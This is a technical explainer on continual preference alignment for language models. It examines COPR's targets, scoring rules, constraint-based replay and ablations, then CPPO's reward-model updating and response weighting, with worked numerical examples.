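In the February 2024 version, Zhang and colleagues tried four values of $\beta$ on their three tasks, using a scoring rule that gives a pair these advantages of ±0.5. The table shows the average score after all three tasks alongside the target each $\beta$ would set for the worked pair.

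| β | Target for the preferred response (old value 0.30) | Final average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9999 | 0.761 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.774 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.765 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.694 |

Much of the case for COPR is that it avoids targets close to 0 and 1, yet the score fell by only 0.013 at $\beta=0.1$, where the target is nearly all-or-nothing. It fell much further at $\beta=5$, where the target hardly differs from the old policy. At least on this benchmark, setting the target too close to the old policy lowered the score more than setting it too far away.

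### Turning a ranking into scores

People rank the responses, but the formula needs a numerical score for each. Zhang and colleagues have used three different rules to assign these scores. They avoid using a trained reward model because its training loss always favours a wider gap between the winner's and loser's scores, and a very wide gap would turn the targets into 0s and 1s.

**Linear scores.** Number the $J$ responses from worst ($j=1$) to best ($j=J$). The 2024 versions give the response in position $j$ the advantage

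$$A(y_j)=\frac{2j-J-1}{J}$$

Two responses get −0.5 and +0.5, and four get −0.75, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.75.

The argument for even spacing comes from the first moments of reward-model training. Suppose all the rewards start near zero. The model then gives every comparison a 50% chance of going either way, so each win pushes a response's reward up by half the learning rate $\eta$, and each loss pushes it down by the same amount. The response in position $j$ wins $j-1$ comparisons and loses $J-j$, so its reward becomes

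$$\tfrac{\eta}{2}\big[(j-1)-(J-j)\big]=\eta\,j-\tfrac{\eta}{2}(J+1)$$

This is linear in $j$. As Zhang and colleagues say, the pattern holds only while the rewards are small, because the updates shrink as the model assigns the ranking a higher probability. They see an under-trained reward model as an advantage, citing Azar and colleagues' finding that underfitting the reward helps keep the policy near its reference. The argument also assumes that each reward can change independently, but in a real network, training on one response changes the scores of others.

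A linear score depends only on rank, so an excellent answer paired with a dangerous one gets the same gap as a pair of summaries that differ by a comma. The gap also shrinks as the list grows, because neighbours in a list of $J$ responses are $2/J$ apart. Two answers that score 1 apart as a pair would score 0.5 apart as neighbours in a list of four.

**Gaussian scores.** The early version also offers a random rule: draw $J$ numbers from a normal distribution with mean zero, sort them and assign them to the responses by rank. It justifies this by citing other researchers' finding that well-trained reward models give roughly normal scores. But the overall distribution of scores doesn't show how far apart two particular responses should be. With two responses and a standard deviation of 1, the gap is below 0.1 in about 6% of draws and above 3 in about 3%. The gap has no upper limit, so an occasional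 target will be extreme.

The two rules performed about equally well. In the March 2024 version, Zhang and colleagues report a final average of 0.863 for linear scores and 0.855 for Gaussian ones. Backward transfer was +0.006 and −0.021. The averages just after learning each task, calculated with the formula given earlier, were 0.859 and 0.869, so the Gaussian version seems to have learned slightly more and then forgotten slightly more. The table has no error bars, and these differences are small enough to be noise.

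**Beta-scaled scores.** The 2025 version keeps the even spacing but draws the overall scale at random, within limits:

$$A(y_j)=r_x\,\frac{2j-J-1}{J-1},\qquad r_x\sim\mathrm{Beta}(J-1,\,2)$$

The best response gets $r_x$, the worst gets $-r_x$, and $r_x$ always lies between 0 and 1. The Beta distribution comes from an assumption about the true rewards. If the rewards of $J$ responses are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, then the distance $a$ from the lowest to the highest has the density

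$$f(a)=J(J-1)\,a^{J-2}(1-a)$$

which is Beta($J-1$, 2). Its average is $(J-1)/(J+1)$, or 0.33 for two responses and 0.6 for four. A longer list tends to include more extreme answers, so its scores should spread further. (Running from $-r_x$ to $r_x$ doubles that distance, but a constant factor only changes the meaning of $\beta$.)

As Zhang and colleagues intend, the bound limits the preferred response's target, which no draw can push above 0.96 for the worked pair with $\beta=0.5$. But any $r_x$ below 0.21 leaves the target favouring the response that people rejected, and this happens on 38% of draws. The model still moves in the right direction, but how far it moves depends on a random draw that is unrelated to how strongly anyone preferred the winner.

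The Beta rule may not have improved the final average, which rose from 0.774 in the February 2024 version to 0.778 in the 2025 version. That increase is within the reported uncertainty, and the fitting loss also changed between versions. When several people have judged the same pair, a developer could use their votes instead of the Beta rule. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 9-to-1 vote implies a reward gap of $\log 9\approx2.2$, and a 6-to-4 vote implies a gap of about 0.4.

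### How the target differs from those of DPO and IPO

We can compare all three methods by the change they target in a pair's log-odds relative to the reference policy. In the notation of the DPO loss, this change is $\rho_\theta(x,y_w)-\rho_\theta(x,y_l)$.

| Method | Change in log-odds that minimises the loss on one pair |
|---|---|
| DPO | None; a larger change always lowers the loss |
| IPO | $1/(2\tau)$ |
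| COPR, linear scores | $1/\beta$ |
| COPR, Beta-scaled scores | $2r_x/\beta$, different for each draw |

For the worked pair with $\beta=1$, COPR makes no further correction when the preferred response's probability reaches 0.54, while DPO still gives the pair a gradient weight of 0.27. That weight falls to 0.05 at a probability of 0.90 and to 0.004 at 0.99, but never reaches zero.

DPO's target is unbounded because each pair usually has a single label, so the data looks unanimous. If 73% of labellers chose one response and 27% the other, DPO's average loss would be lowest at a margin of 1, which is COPR's target with linear scores. For pairs, linear COPR therefore has the same target as DPO with every label softened to 73%, regardless of which responses are in the pair.

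IPO, or identity preference optimisation, is a method that Azar and colleagues proposed in 2023 to stop this overfitting. It replaces DPO's loss with a squared error around a fixed margin:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\rho_\theta(x,y_w)-\rho_\theta(x,y_l)-\frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2\Big]$$

Setting $\tau=\beta/2$ in IPO gives the same target as linear COPR on a pair. With $\beta=0.5$ and $\tau=0.25$, for example, the target in both is to raise the log-odds by 2. COPR also handles longer lists and stores each target as a constraint on later updates. If an IPO developer replays an old pair with the latest checkpoint as the reference, the target becomes another $1/(2\tau)$ increase on top of what the model has already learned, whereas a stored COPR target doesn't change.

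IPO has a finite target but did slightly worse than DPO in the experiments, so a finite target does not seem to be enough to prevent forgetting. With 5% replay on the three tasks, Zhang and colleagues report a final average of 0.736 for IPO and 0.758 for DPO, with backward transfer of −0.028 and −0.024 respectively. COPR's average was 0.778. On the groups of domains, IPO scored 0.849 and DPO 0.858, a difference well within the uncertainty. The appendix describes IPO with a sentence that the February 2024 version used for another method, PRO. This may be only an editing mistake, since the reported scores are not PRO's, but it leaves some doubt about what the IPO runs did.

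The evidence on variety is more favourable to COPR. The share of two-word sequences that were distinct was 0.686 in human text, 0.661 in text generated by COPR and 0.419 in text generated by DPO with replay. The gap between the probabilities of the winning and losing responses in the replay data also grew much more under DPO. Both results would be expected if an unbounded target narrows the model's output, but they don't isolate the target's effect, because COPR also has an extra supervised loss and a constraint on old tasks, and the diversity table leaves out IPO.

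### What Proposition 1 requires

COPR matches relative probabilities within a small set of responses, but the aim is to match the whole optimal policy. By Proposition 1 in the paper, the model is identical to the optimal policy if both have the same relative probabilities within every proper subset of two or more possible responses.

To prove this, suppose the model's relative probabilities match the optimal policy's on every set of responses. Within each set, the model's probabilities then equal the optimal ones times some constant $\gamma$. Two sets that share a response must have the same $\gamma$, and a chain of overlapping sets can cover every response, so a single $\gamma$ applies to all of them. Both policies' probabilities add up to one, so $\gamma=1$.

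The proof is correct, but real datasets are far from meeting its condition. A chain of overlapping pairs (A with B, B with C and so on) would be enough, but it would have to include every possible response, and preference datasets usually have only two per prompt. The proposition shows that the method has the right goal, but not how close two responses will bring the model to it. Any success with so little data comes from the network applying what it learns from one prompt to others, which only experiments can confirm.

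Suppose the model in the worked example could also give a third response C, a rambling answer that nobody rated and whose true advantage is −2. The previous model gives A (the preferred response), B and C probabilities of 0.27, 0.63 and 0.10. With $\beta=1$, the first row below is the true optimal policy, and the other rows are two policies that training on A and B alone can't distinguish from it.

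| Policy | A | B | C | KL divergence from the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0.529 | 0.454 | 0.016 | 0 |
| C unchanged | 0.484 | 0.416 | 0.100 | 0.10 |
| C takes over | 0.054 | 0.046 | 0.900 | 3.39 |

In every row, A has 54% of the combined probability of A and B, so the fitting loss is zero. But in the last row, the model produces a rambling response nine times out of ten, and the response people preferred is only a fifth as likely as it was before training.

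### When all the sampled responses become less likely

Zhang and colleagues call this failure probability reduction. Let $p$ be the total probability that the optimal policy gives to the sampled responses. A model that fits their relative probabilities perfectly gives them a total of $\gamma p$, and its divergence from the optimal policy is at least

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*)\;\ge\;\gamma p\log\gamma+(1-\gamma p)\log\frac{1-\gamma p}{1-p}$$

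The right-hand side is zero at $\gamma=1$ and grows as $\gamma$ moves away in either direction. Because $\gamma p$ can't exceed one, when $p$ is close to one $\gamma$ can be only slightly above one, though it can be far below it. In the table, $p$ is 0.98 and the last row has $\gamma=0.10$.

For real responses the bound is much less informative. A 100-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.5 has a total probability of about $10^{-30}$, so two such answers account for almost none of the policy's probability. Even with $p=0.001$, the bound stays below about 0.001 however far $\gamma$ falls. The divergence itself could still be large, because this is only a lower bound. Two training runs provide more useful evidence. The SteamSHP judge gave lower scores in the run where the sampled responses lost probability than in the normal run.

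The fitting loss can't correct the problem, since multiplying all the sampled probabilities by the same factor leaves it unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore add an ordinary supervised loss on the best response:

$$\mathcal{J}_t=\mathcal{J}_t^{\mathrm{fit}}-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_t}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_{\mathrm{best}}\mid x)\big]$$

The total probability of the sampled responses can't be lower than that of the best one, so a term that holds up the best response's probability keeps the total from collapsing. The term is also expected to make the text more fluent. The Thomson developers added a similar term to DPO.

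The supervised loss has no finite target, however, and it pulls the model past COPR's target. With the 2025 version's squared-error fitting loss and the worked pair at $\beta=1$, the combined loss is lowest when the preferred response has a relative probability of about 0.68. Training would therefore settle above the calculated target of 0.54, though still far from certainty.

The supervised term made little difference in practice. Removing it lowered the final average from 0.778 to 0.772, about the size of the reported uncertainty, while removing the fitting loss lowered it to 0.733. Zhang and colleagues found the same in the February 2024 version and suggested that the fitting loss already makes preferred responses more probable. It can, but their own analysis shows that this isn't guaranteed. A more likely explanation is that preferred responses rarely lost probability in these runs. The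 supervised term is still an easy safeguard, and logging the preferred response's log-probability would show whether a particular run needs it.

### Whole responses and their length

The derivation uses the probability of a whole response, which is the product of its token probabilities. None of the three versions gives a rule for length. The February 2024 version classes COPR as "trajectory-wise" (working on complete responses) and includes a few lines of code that multiply each probability by exp(advantage/β) and divide by the total. As written, this code would fail on long responses. A 200-token response with a probability of 0.5 per token has a total probability of about $6\times10^{-61}$, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. If the probabilities of both responses round to zero, the target is zero divided by zero. Calculating with logarithms avoids this.

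Length also affects the targets. Suppose the preferred response has 60 tokens and the other has 50, with an average log-probability of −1 per token in both. The shorter response is then $e^{10}$ times more probable, so the preferred response's relative probability is 0.00005 before training. Linear scores with $\beta=0.5$ raise its target to just 0.0003. For most pairs of ordinary length, the relative probabilities would be close to 0 or 1 before training began, so no sensible $\beta$ could keep the targets in the moderate range that Zhang and colleagues describe.

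The plots by Zhang and colleagues in the 2025 version suggest that the code averages log-probabilities over tokens instead. The plotted sum of log-probabilities for a prompt's responses lies roughly between −2 and −4, but without averaging, a single 100-token answer with a probability of 0.5 per token would have a log-probability of −69. With averaging, the two responses in the example start out equal, and the target for the preferred one is a moderate 0.88.

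But the derivation no longer holds with averaging. Dividing the optimal policy's log-probability by the response's length $|y|$ turns the partition function's contribution into $\log Z_t(x)/|y|$, which doesn't cancel between responses of different lengths. The targets may still work well, but they are no longer the optimal policy's relative probabilities, and Proposition 1 does not apply to them.

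Averaging also changes the scale of $\beta$, as it did in the Thomson models' loss. The recommended range of 0.1 to 1 therefore may not apply to an implementation of COPR that follows the equations and uses whole-response probabilities.

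## Fitting the new target while holding the old ones in place

After COPR calculates how probable each new response should be, training has to move the model toward those targets without moving it away from the earlier ones. The 2023 version applies the same kind of loss to old and new examples. The 2025 version, published at the ACL conference, sets a limit for each old task and puts more weight on any task that exceeds its limit.

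### The 2023 version

Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2023), in *COPF*, compare the model with its target on the responses $Y_x$ available for a prompt. They rescale the model's own probabilities to add to one over those responses, which gives $P_\theta(y\mid Y_x)$, and minimise the KL divergence from the target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{fit}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_t}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_\theta(\cdot\mid Y_x)\,\|\,P_t^*(\cdot\mid Y_x)\big)$$

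They also keep 1% of each earlier dataset, along with the targets from that time, and mix these examples into the new training data. A replayed prompt from task $i$ gets the same loss with its old target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reg}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim R_i}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_\theta(\cdot\mid Y_x)\,\|\,P_i^*(\cdot\mid Y_x)\big)$$

This is easy to implement, but the old tasks get very little weight. If three tasks are equally large, replayed examples make up only about 2% of the data for the third.

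### Why this is more than replay

Replaying old pairs with DPO keeps widening the gap between the winning and losing responses, whereas a stored COPR target stays fixed, so training corrects drift in either direction. If the recorded value for the preferred response is 0.54, training raises a value that has drifted down to 0.40 and lowers one that has drifted up to 0.90. This is function regularisation, because the penalty depends on what the model outputs for old prompts, not on how its parameters have changed.

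DER++, the replay method mentioned earlier, stores the model's own outputs, including its mistakes. COPR instead stores the calculated target, which the model may not have reached, so replaying an example can still improve performance on an old task.

Each stored example needs its prompt and responses, a target log-probability for each response, and the number of the task it came from. For a pair, one target is enough because the two probabilities add to one. The developer doesn't have to keep the old models, which would take about 14 GB each for 7 billion parameters at 16-bit precision. With the random scoring rules described earlier, the developer should draw the scores once and save the resulting targets, so that an example's targets don't change each time it comes up.

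### Why the loss changed

The KL divergence above weights each response by its current probability under the model. Zhang and colleagues point out in the 2025 version that a good response the model has never seen will usually have a low probability, so the loss would largely ignore it. They replaced it with a squared difference of log-probabilities that counts every response equally:

$$\mathcal{J}_t^{\mathrm{fit}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_t}\;\frac{1}{|Y_x|}\sum_{y\in Y_x}\big[\log P_\theta(y\mid Y_x)-\log P_t^*(y\mid Y_x)\big]^2$$

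The next table shows how strongly each loss pushes on a pair's log-odds at the start of training. It uses linear scores with $\beta=1$, so the target log-odds are always 1 higher than the old ones.

| Preferred response's relative probability | Target | Push from KL | Push from squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.85 |

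For the response at 0.01, the squared loss pushes almost 100 times as hard.

The criticism of KL applies to the published formula but not to the code that Zhang and colleagues printed in February 2024. Their code passes the arguments to PyTorch's KL function in an order that weights each response by its target probability instead of its current one. With that weighting, the push in the first row would still be only about 0.02, because the target probability of an unlikely response is also low.

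The squared loss, though, can put a lot of weight on differences that no user would notice. Suppose the probability of a rejected response drifts from its target of 0.001 to 0.0001, while that of a response in another pair drifts from 0.5 to 0.4. The squared loss is about 64 times larger for the first pair. The KL loss is about 30 times larger for the second, which seems closer to what matters in use.

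No experiment isolates the effect of the new loss. Between the February 2024 and 2025 versions, backward transfer improved from −0.029 to −0.019, but the scoring rule also changed.

### One constraint per old task

The February 2024 version, which still used the KL loss, introduced a separate constraint for each old task. The 2025 version keeps the constraints and uses the squared loss in them:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathcal{J}_t(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathcal{J}_{C_i}(\theta)\le 0\quad(i=1,\dots,t-1)$$

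$$\mathcal{J}_{C_i}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim R_i}\;\frac{1}{|Y_x|}\sum_{y\in Y_x}\big[\log P_\theta(y\mid Y_x)-\log P_i^*(y\mid Y_x)\big]^2-d_i$$

Here $\mathcal{J}_t$ is the fitting loss plus the supervised loss on the best response. The threshold $d_i$ is the model's loss on the old task at the start of the current update, so the model must end the update no further from the old targets, on average, than it began.

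A neural network can't solve this problem directly, so Zhang and colleagues turn each constraint into a penalty with its own adjustable weight, a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda_i$:

$$\min_\theta\max_{\lambda\ge0}\;\Big[\mathcal{J}_t(\theta)+\sum_{i<t}\lambda_i\,\mathcal{J}_{C_i}(\theta)\Big]$$

Training alternates between two updates. One lowers the total loss by changing the model, and the other raises the multiplier of any old task whose loss is above its threshold:

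$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\frac{\eta}{\Lambda}\,\nabla_\theta\Big[\mathcal{J}_t+\sum_{i<t}\lambda_i\mathcal{J}_{C_i}\Big],\qquad \Lambda=1+\sum_{i<t}\lambda_i$$

$$\ln\lambda_i\leftarrow\ln\lambda_i+\alpha\,\lambda_i\,\mathcal{J}_{C_i}(\theta)$$

Here $\eta$ and $\alpha$ are the learning rates for the model and the multipliers. Working with the logarithm keeps every multiplier positive, and dividing by $\Lambda$ stops the steps from growing as the multipliers rise.

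*SAMBAR* (2026), a paper on robot-control models, explains that a fixed penalty leads to a compromise between the two goals, whereas a multiplier keeps rising until the model meets the constraint.

A full update goes as follows:

1. Freeze the current model. Use it to calculate and save the target log-probabilities for all the new data.
2. Measure the current model's loss on the stored examples from each old task. Save these values as the thresholds, and choose starting values for the multipliers.
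3. For each batch of new and replayed examples, calculate the losses, then update the model and the multipliers.
4. After training, add a random sample of the new data to the store, with its saved targets.

Calculating all the targets in advance means that the frozen model doesn't have to stay in memory during training.

### A multiplier over three steps

Suppose there is one old task, summarisation, with a threshold of 0.10. Its multiplier starts at 1, and we set $\alpha=2$, far higher than in a real run, to make the changes easy to see.

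| Step | Summarisation loss | Amount above threshold | Multiplier before | Multiplier after | New task's share of the weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | +0.20 | 1.00 | 1.49 | 40% |
| 2 | 0.25 | +0.15 | 1.49 | 2.33 | 30% |
| 3 | 0.06 | −0.04 | 2.33 | 1.94 | 34% |

In the first step, $\ln\lambda$ goes from 0 to $2\times1\times0.20=0.40$, so $\lambda$ becomes 1.49. In the second step, the loss is lower but still above the limit, and $\lambda$ rises by even more because the rule multiplies the excess by $\lambda$. By the third step, the loss is back within the limit, and the new task regains some of its weight.

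*Primal Dual Continual Learning* (Elenter, Javidi and colleagues, 2023) uses the more standard rule, $\lambda_i\leftarrow\max(0,\lambda_i+\alpha\,\mathcal{J}_{C_i})$. The same excess always adds the same amount to the multiplier, and the multiplier can fall to zero when the model comfortably meets the constraint, so that the constraint no longer has any effect. In COPR, the multiplier can shrink towards zero but never reach it, so old examples keep pulling the model towards their targets even when the constraint is met.

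Elenter and colleagues also show that the best value of a multiplier approximates how fast the new task's lowest achievable loss rises as the old task's threshold is made stricter. If the multiplier is 2, making the threshold stricter by 0.01 raises that loss by at least about 0.02, apart from an error term. They use the multipliers to give harder tasks more space in the store, whereas COPR keeps the same percentage of every task. A developer could also log the multipliers to see which old task conflicts most with the new data.

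*From Weights to Features* (2026) warns that optimising the multipliers during training is often unstable, and avoids this by adding a quadratic term in the multipliers. The best multiplier is then proportional to the current excess, with no learning rate to tune. But this amounts to penalising the squared excess, so training again settles at a compromise unless that penalty is very strong.

### Where the gain comes from

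Zhang and colleagues tested the 2025 method on their three tasks with parts of it removed or replaced. The last column is calculated with the formula given earlier.

| Version | Final average | Backward transfer | Average just after learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.778 | −0.019 | 0.791 |
| No constraint | 0.712 | −0.056 | 0.749 |
| Plain replay instead of the constraint | 0.752 | −0.025 | 0.769 |
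| Multiplier fixed at 1 | 0.759 | −0.028 | 0.778 |
| No fitting term | 0.733 | −0.044 | 0.762 |
| No supervised term | 0.772 | −0.017 | 0.783 |

Removing the constraint lowers the average most, by 0.066. Plain replay recovers 0.040 of that, so most of the benefit comes simply from training on old examples. A constraint with a fixed multiplier adds another 0.007, which is little more than the reported uncertainty, and letting the multiplier change adds the remaining 0.019. With a fixed multiplier, COPR's average would be about the same as the 0.758 for DPO with replay.

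The replay and fixed-multiplier runs may have been almost the same experiment. The February 2024 version describes its replay run as replacing $\mathcal{J}_{C_i}$ with the fitting loss for the old task. These two losses differ only by the constant $d_i$, which doesn't affect the model's gradient, so with a multiplier of 1 they would train the model in the same way. This would explain the similar scores, but then the ablation can't show whether fitting stored targets works better than replay with an ordinary preference loss.

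The run without a constraint has a stranger problem. Its average incremental accuracy is 0.720, compared with 0.847 for the full method. The two runs should have the same score after the first stage, because there are no old tasks yet. The figures then imply that the unconstrained model was 0.315 behind after the second task but only 0.066 behind after the third, and it is hard to see how it caught up so much without any old data. The gap of 0.066 also comes mostly from lower scores just after learning, although the constraint is meant to prevent forgetting. The figures may contain a mistake, or the runs may differ in some other way, so this row is weak evidence for how much the constraint helps.

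It is also unclear how far the multipliers moved, because Zhang and colleagues report neither the starting values nor how they changed. In the February 2024 version, they used $\alpha=0.001$, batches of 64 and one pass over the data, or roughly 430 steps for the film reviews. If a multiplier starts at 1 and updates once per batch with a constant excess of 0.1, it ends at only 1.04. It would double only if the excess averaged more than 1.

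The tests of $\alpha$ add to the doubt. At $\alpha=0.0001$, a multiplier should change even less, yet the average was 0.772, compared with 0.774 at the usual setting and 0.761 with the multiplier fixed at 1. The adjustable multipliers may have started at a value other than 1 that happened to work better. A developer should therefore try several fixed multipliers before concluding that automatic adjustment is worthwhile. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.1 lowered the average to 0.741 and barely changed backward transfer. The faster-changing multipliers seem to have held back new learning without preventing any more forgetting.

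The fitting term matters much more than the supervised one. Without the fitting term, the model learns new preferences only by imitating the best response. Removing the supervised term slightly improves backward transfer, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the model learning less in the first place.

### Costs and assumptions

COPR needs some old data, though it may not need much. In the February 2024 version, the final average was 0.764 with 1% replay and 0.784 with 10%. For the first two tasks, 1% means 352 questions and 148 summarisation prompts. Forgetting was worse with the smaller sample, at −0.041 compared with −0.019. Backward transfer also varied with the order of the tasks, from −0.006 to −0.049 across four orders, but the final average stayed between 0.762 and 0.784.

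The developer also has to decide where one task ends and the next begins, because each boundary fixes a new set of targets and thresholds. Feedback that arrives continuously has no natural boundaries, and treating each day's batch as a task would create 365 constraints in a year. Users don't have to label their prompts by task once the model is in use.

Each added constraint leaves less room for new learning. If every multiplier is 1, the new task has half the total weight with one old task and a tenth with nine. The multipliers also become harder to estimate. With 5% replay, a random batch of 64 in the third stage contains about six old examples, and on average fewer than two of them are summarisation prompts. Measuring the old losses on a larger sample every few dozen steps would give steadier multipliers. Elenter and colleagues' algorithm likewise allows several model updates for each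 multiplier update. Combining old batches that cover the same topic would limit the number of constraints.

The thresholds cause two further problems. They come from the model at the start of each update, so small increases in loss can accumulate. If the loss on summaries rises from 0.10 to 0.12 during one update, the next update accepts 0.12 as its limit. Keeping the lowest threshold so far would prevent this. The thresholds can also be too strict. If the model has matched its old targets perfectly, the threshold is zero, so any change breaks the constraint and the multiplier can only rise. Adding a small tolerance would avoid this. Elenter and colleagues treat the tolerance as a design requirement, which could come from regulation, for example in medicine.

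Each constraint also limits only an average loss. If the loss falls by 0.02 on 900 ordinary questions and rises by 0.18 on 100 dangerous requests, the average doesn't change and neither does the multiplier. A separate constraint for refusals would reveal the increase. Elenter and colleagues also analyse a version with a separate constraint for every stored example.

Finally, COPR assumes that the old targets are still right. Chen and colleagues describe it as suppressing collisions between new and old preferences, but this suppression is harmful when people have changed their minds. In the earlier example of long and short summaries, the old target gave the long summary a probability of 88%. If new feedback lowers this to 50%, the squared loss on the stored pair is about 1.2, and at 12% it is about 4. The better the model learns the new preference, the more the multiplier rises, pushing the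 model back toward the old target. When a multiplier climbs quickly, the developer should read the stored examples with the highest losses before treating the change as forgetting. If people have reversed the preference, the developer should give those examples new targets or remove them from the store, then recalculate the threshold.

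## Updating the reward model and the policy with reinforcement learning

DPO and COPR learn from stored responses, whereas reinforcement learning uses a reward model to score new responses from the policy. A developer must therefore keep both the reward model and the policy up to date, and either can lose what it learned earlier. Zhang, Lei and colleagues designed CPPO (continual proximal policy optimisation) to update both without any old data. They tested it on the two sets of Reddit summary judgments described earlier, first the set on relationship posts and then the set on other topics.

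### Keeping the reward model accurate

When the second set of judgments arrives, CPPO continues training the existing 1.3-billion-parameter reward model for five passes over the new comparisons, with a weight-regularisation penalty called MAS. The table shows how often each version gave the higher score to the summary that people preferred.

| Reward model | Relationship posts | Other posts |
|---|---|---|
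| After the first task | 0.744 | |
| After the second task, with the penalty | 0.720 | 0.748 |
| After the second task, without the penalty | 0.697 | 0.750 |

The ordinary update lost 19% of the model's earlier advantage over random guessing, which would score 0.5, on relationship posts, and the penalised update lost 10%. The penalty lowered the score on the new posts by only about 0.001. The test sets contain about 45,000 and 38,000 comparisons, so a difference of 0.02 is far larger than the sampling error.

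The table is missing the first reward model's score on the new posts. If that score was already close to 0.75, the second round of training would have improved it only slightly, and keeping the old model would have avoided the forgetting altogether.

Forgetting in the reward model also seems to affect the policy. In the second stage, the policy trains only on new posts, so it never receives a wrong score for an old one. But ordinary PPO still lost 0.144 points on relationship posts when the reward model had no penalty, and 0.080 when it had one, as scored by a separate 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on all the comparisons. A plausible reason is that the drifted reward model rewards habits suited to the new posts, and the policy carries them over to the old ones.

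### Five kinds of generated response

PPO compares each token's probability under the current policy with its probability under the version that generated the response. If $\rho_i$ is the ratio between them and $A_i$ is the advantage, an estimate of how much better the token turned out than expected, PPO maximises

$$L^{\mathrm{CLIP}}_i=\min\big(\rho_iA_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

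The clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a small factor in one round. CPPO keeps this term and adds a penalty for moving away from the previous task's policy, with two weights for each response $x$:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[w_L(x)\,L^{\mathrm{CLIP}}_i-w_R(x)\,L^{\mathrm{KR}}_i-c\,L^{\mathrm{VF}}_i\big]$$

The learning weight $w_L$ controls how strongly the response's reward affects the policy, and the retention weight $w_R$ controls how strongly the penalty holds its probability in place. (The last term trains the part of the network that predicts rewards, which PPO needs for calculating advantages.)

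The weights are based on the idea that a good policy gives its high-reward responses a high probability. Ideally, the policy would learn only from high-probability responses and protect only high-reward ones, but few responses qualify. At most a fifth of any batch can be two or more standard deviations above the average. CPPO therefore gives every response some weight and adjusts it by type. "High" and "low" below mean at least $k$ standard deviations above or below the batch average.

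| Type | Probability | Reward | Learning weight | Retention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-performance | High | High | Raised | Raised |
| Overfitting | High | Low | Raised | Lowered |
| High-variance | Low | High | Raised | Lowered |
| Noisy | Low | Low | Lowered | Lowered |
| Normal | At least one in the middle range | | 1 | 1 |

Zhang, Lei and colleagues raise both weights for high-performance responses because these are worth keeping. An overfitting response scores badly even though the policy is confident in it, so penalizing changes to its probability would preserve the mistake. A high-variance response is good but rare, and the same penalty would keep it rare. They treat noisy responses as unreliable evidence that could lead the policy to exploit errors in the reward model, so they lower both weights.

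In the fixed version of CPPO, the weights change in proportion to how unusual the response is. For an overfitting response they are

$$w_L=\min\Big(u,\;\frac{P-\mu_P}{k\sigma_P}\Big),\qquad w_R=\max\Big(l,\;2+\frac{R-\mu_R}{k\sigma_R}\Big)$$

where $P$ and $R$ are the response's probability and reward, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the batch means and standard deviations, and $l$ and $u$ are the lowest and highest weights allowed.

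Suppose $k=1$, the limits are 0.5 and 2, probabilities in the batch average 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and rewards average 2.0 with a standard deviation of 1.0. One summary has a probability of 0.45, which is 1.5 standard deviations above average, and a reward of 0.7, which is 1.3 below. It is therefore an overfitting response, with a learning weight of 1.5 and a retention weight of $2-1.3=0.7$. Because the reward is poor, PPO will usually lower the summary's probability. CPPO makes that push 50% stronger and weakens the penalty that resists it.

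For high-variance responses, the printed formulas for the fixed version give a negative learning weight and a raised retention weight, which contradicts the rule in the table. Anyone implementing this version should check the signs.

The learned version gives each response in a batch two temporary parameters, a learning weight and a retention weight, and discards them before the next batch. Gradient descent chooses weights that stay close to 1 but follow the ordering in the table, such as a higher learning weight for high-performance responses than for normal ones. The ordering terms depend only on a response's type, so a response that barely qualifies for a type gets much the same adjustment as an extreme one. These terms also push the learning weights of normal responses slightly below 1 and their retention weights slightly above 1, although the rule is to leave normal responses alone.

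### A cheap penalty on the wrong prompts

A full KL penalty needs the old policy's probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position. For a batch of 512 summaries of 50 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, that comes to about 2.6 GB at 16-bit precision. CPPO uses only the tokens that the model actually wrote:

$$L^{\mathrm{KR}}_i=\big(\log\pi_\theta(x_i)-\log\pi_{t-1}(x_i)\big)^2$$

This takes 50,000 times less memory, or about 51 kilobytes.

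CPPO's weakness is that, without old data, it can apply the penalty only to summaries of the new posts. The ideal objective that Zhang, Lei and colleagues start from applies it to prompts from the previous task. CPPO therefore protects the old behaviour indirectly, to the extent that the model summarises old and new posts in similar ways.

### What the CPPO ablation found

The next table shows the judge's score for each task right after training on that task, and how much the first task's score fell during training on the second. A negative value for the fall means the score improved.

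| Version | First task | Second task | Fall on first task |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPPO, learned weights | 3.18 | 3.09 | −0.16 |
| CPPO, fixed weights | 3.02 | 2.98 | −0.16 |
| Learning weight fixed at 1 | 2.84 | 2.75 | −0.03 |
| Retention weight fixed at 1 | 2.48 | 2.52 | 0.05 |
| No retention penalty | 2.01 | 2.44 | 0.14 |
| Ordinary PPO | 2.63 | 2.69 | 0.08 |

Without the penalty, the learning weights lowered the first-task score to 2.01, compared with 2.63 for ordinary PPO, and training became unstable, probably because these weights enlarge the steps on the most extreme responses. Adding a constant penalty raised the score only to 2.48. The learning weights helped only when the retention weights also varied, so a developer should not adopt them alone.

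The ablation omits ordinary PPO with a constant penalty. Training curves for the second task show that this combination was steadier than PPO but learned slowly. Without its final scores, it is hard to tell how much of CPPO's gain comes from sorting the responses and how much from having a penalty at all.

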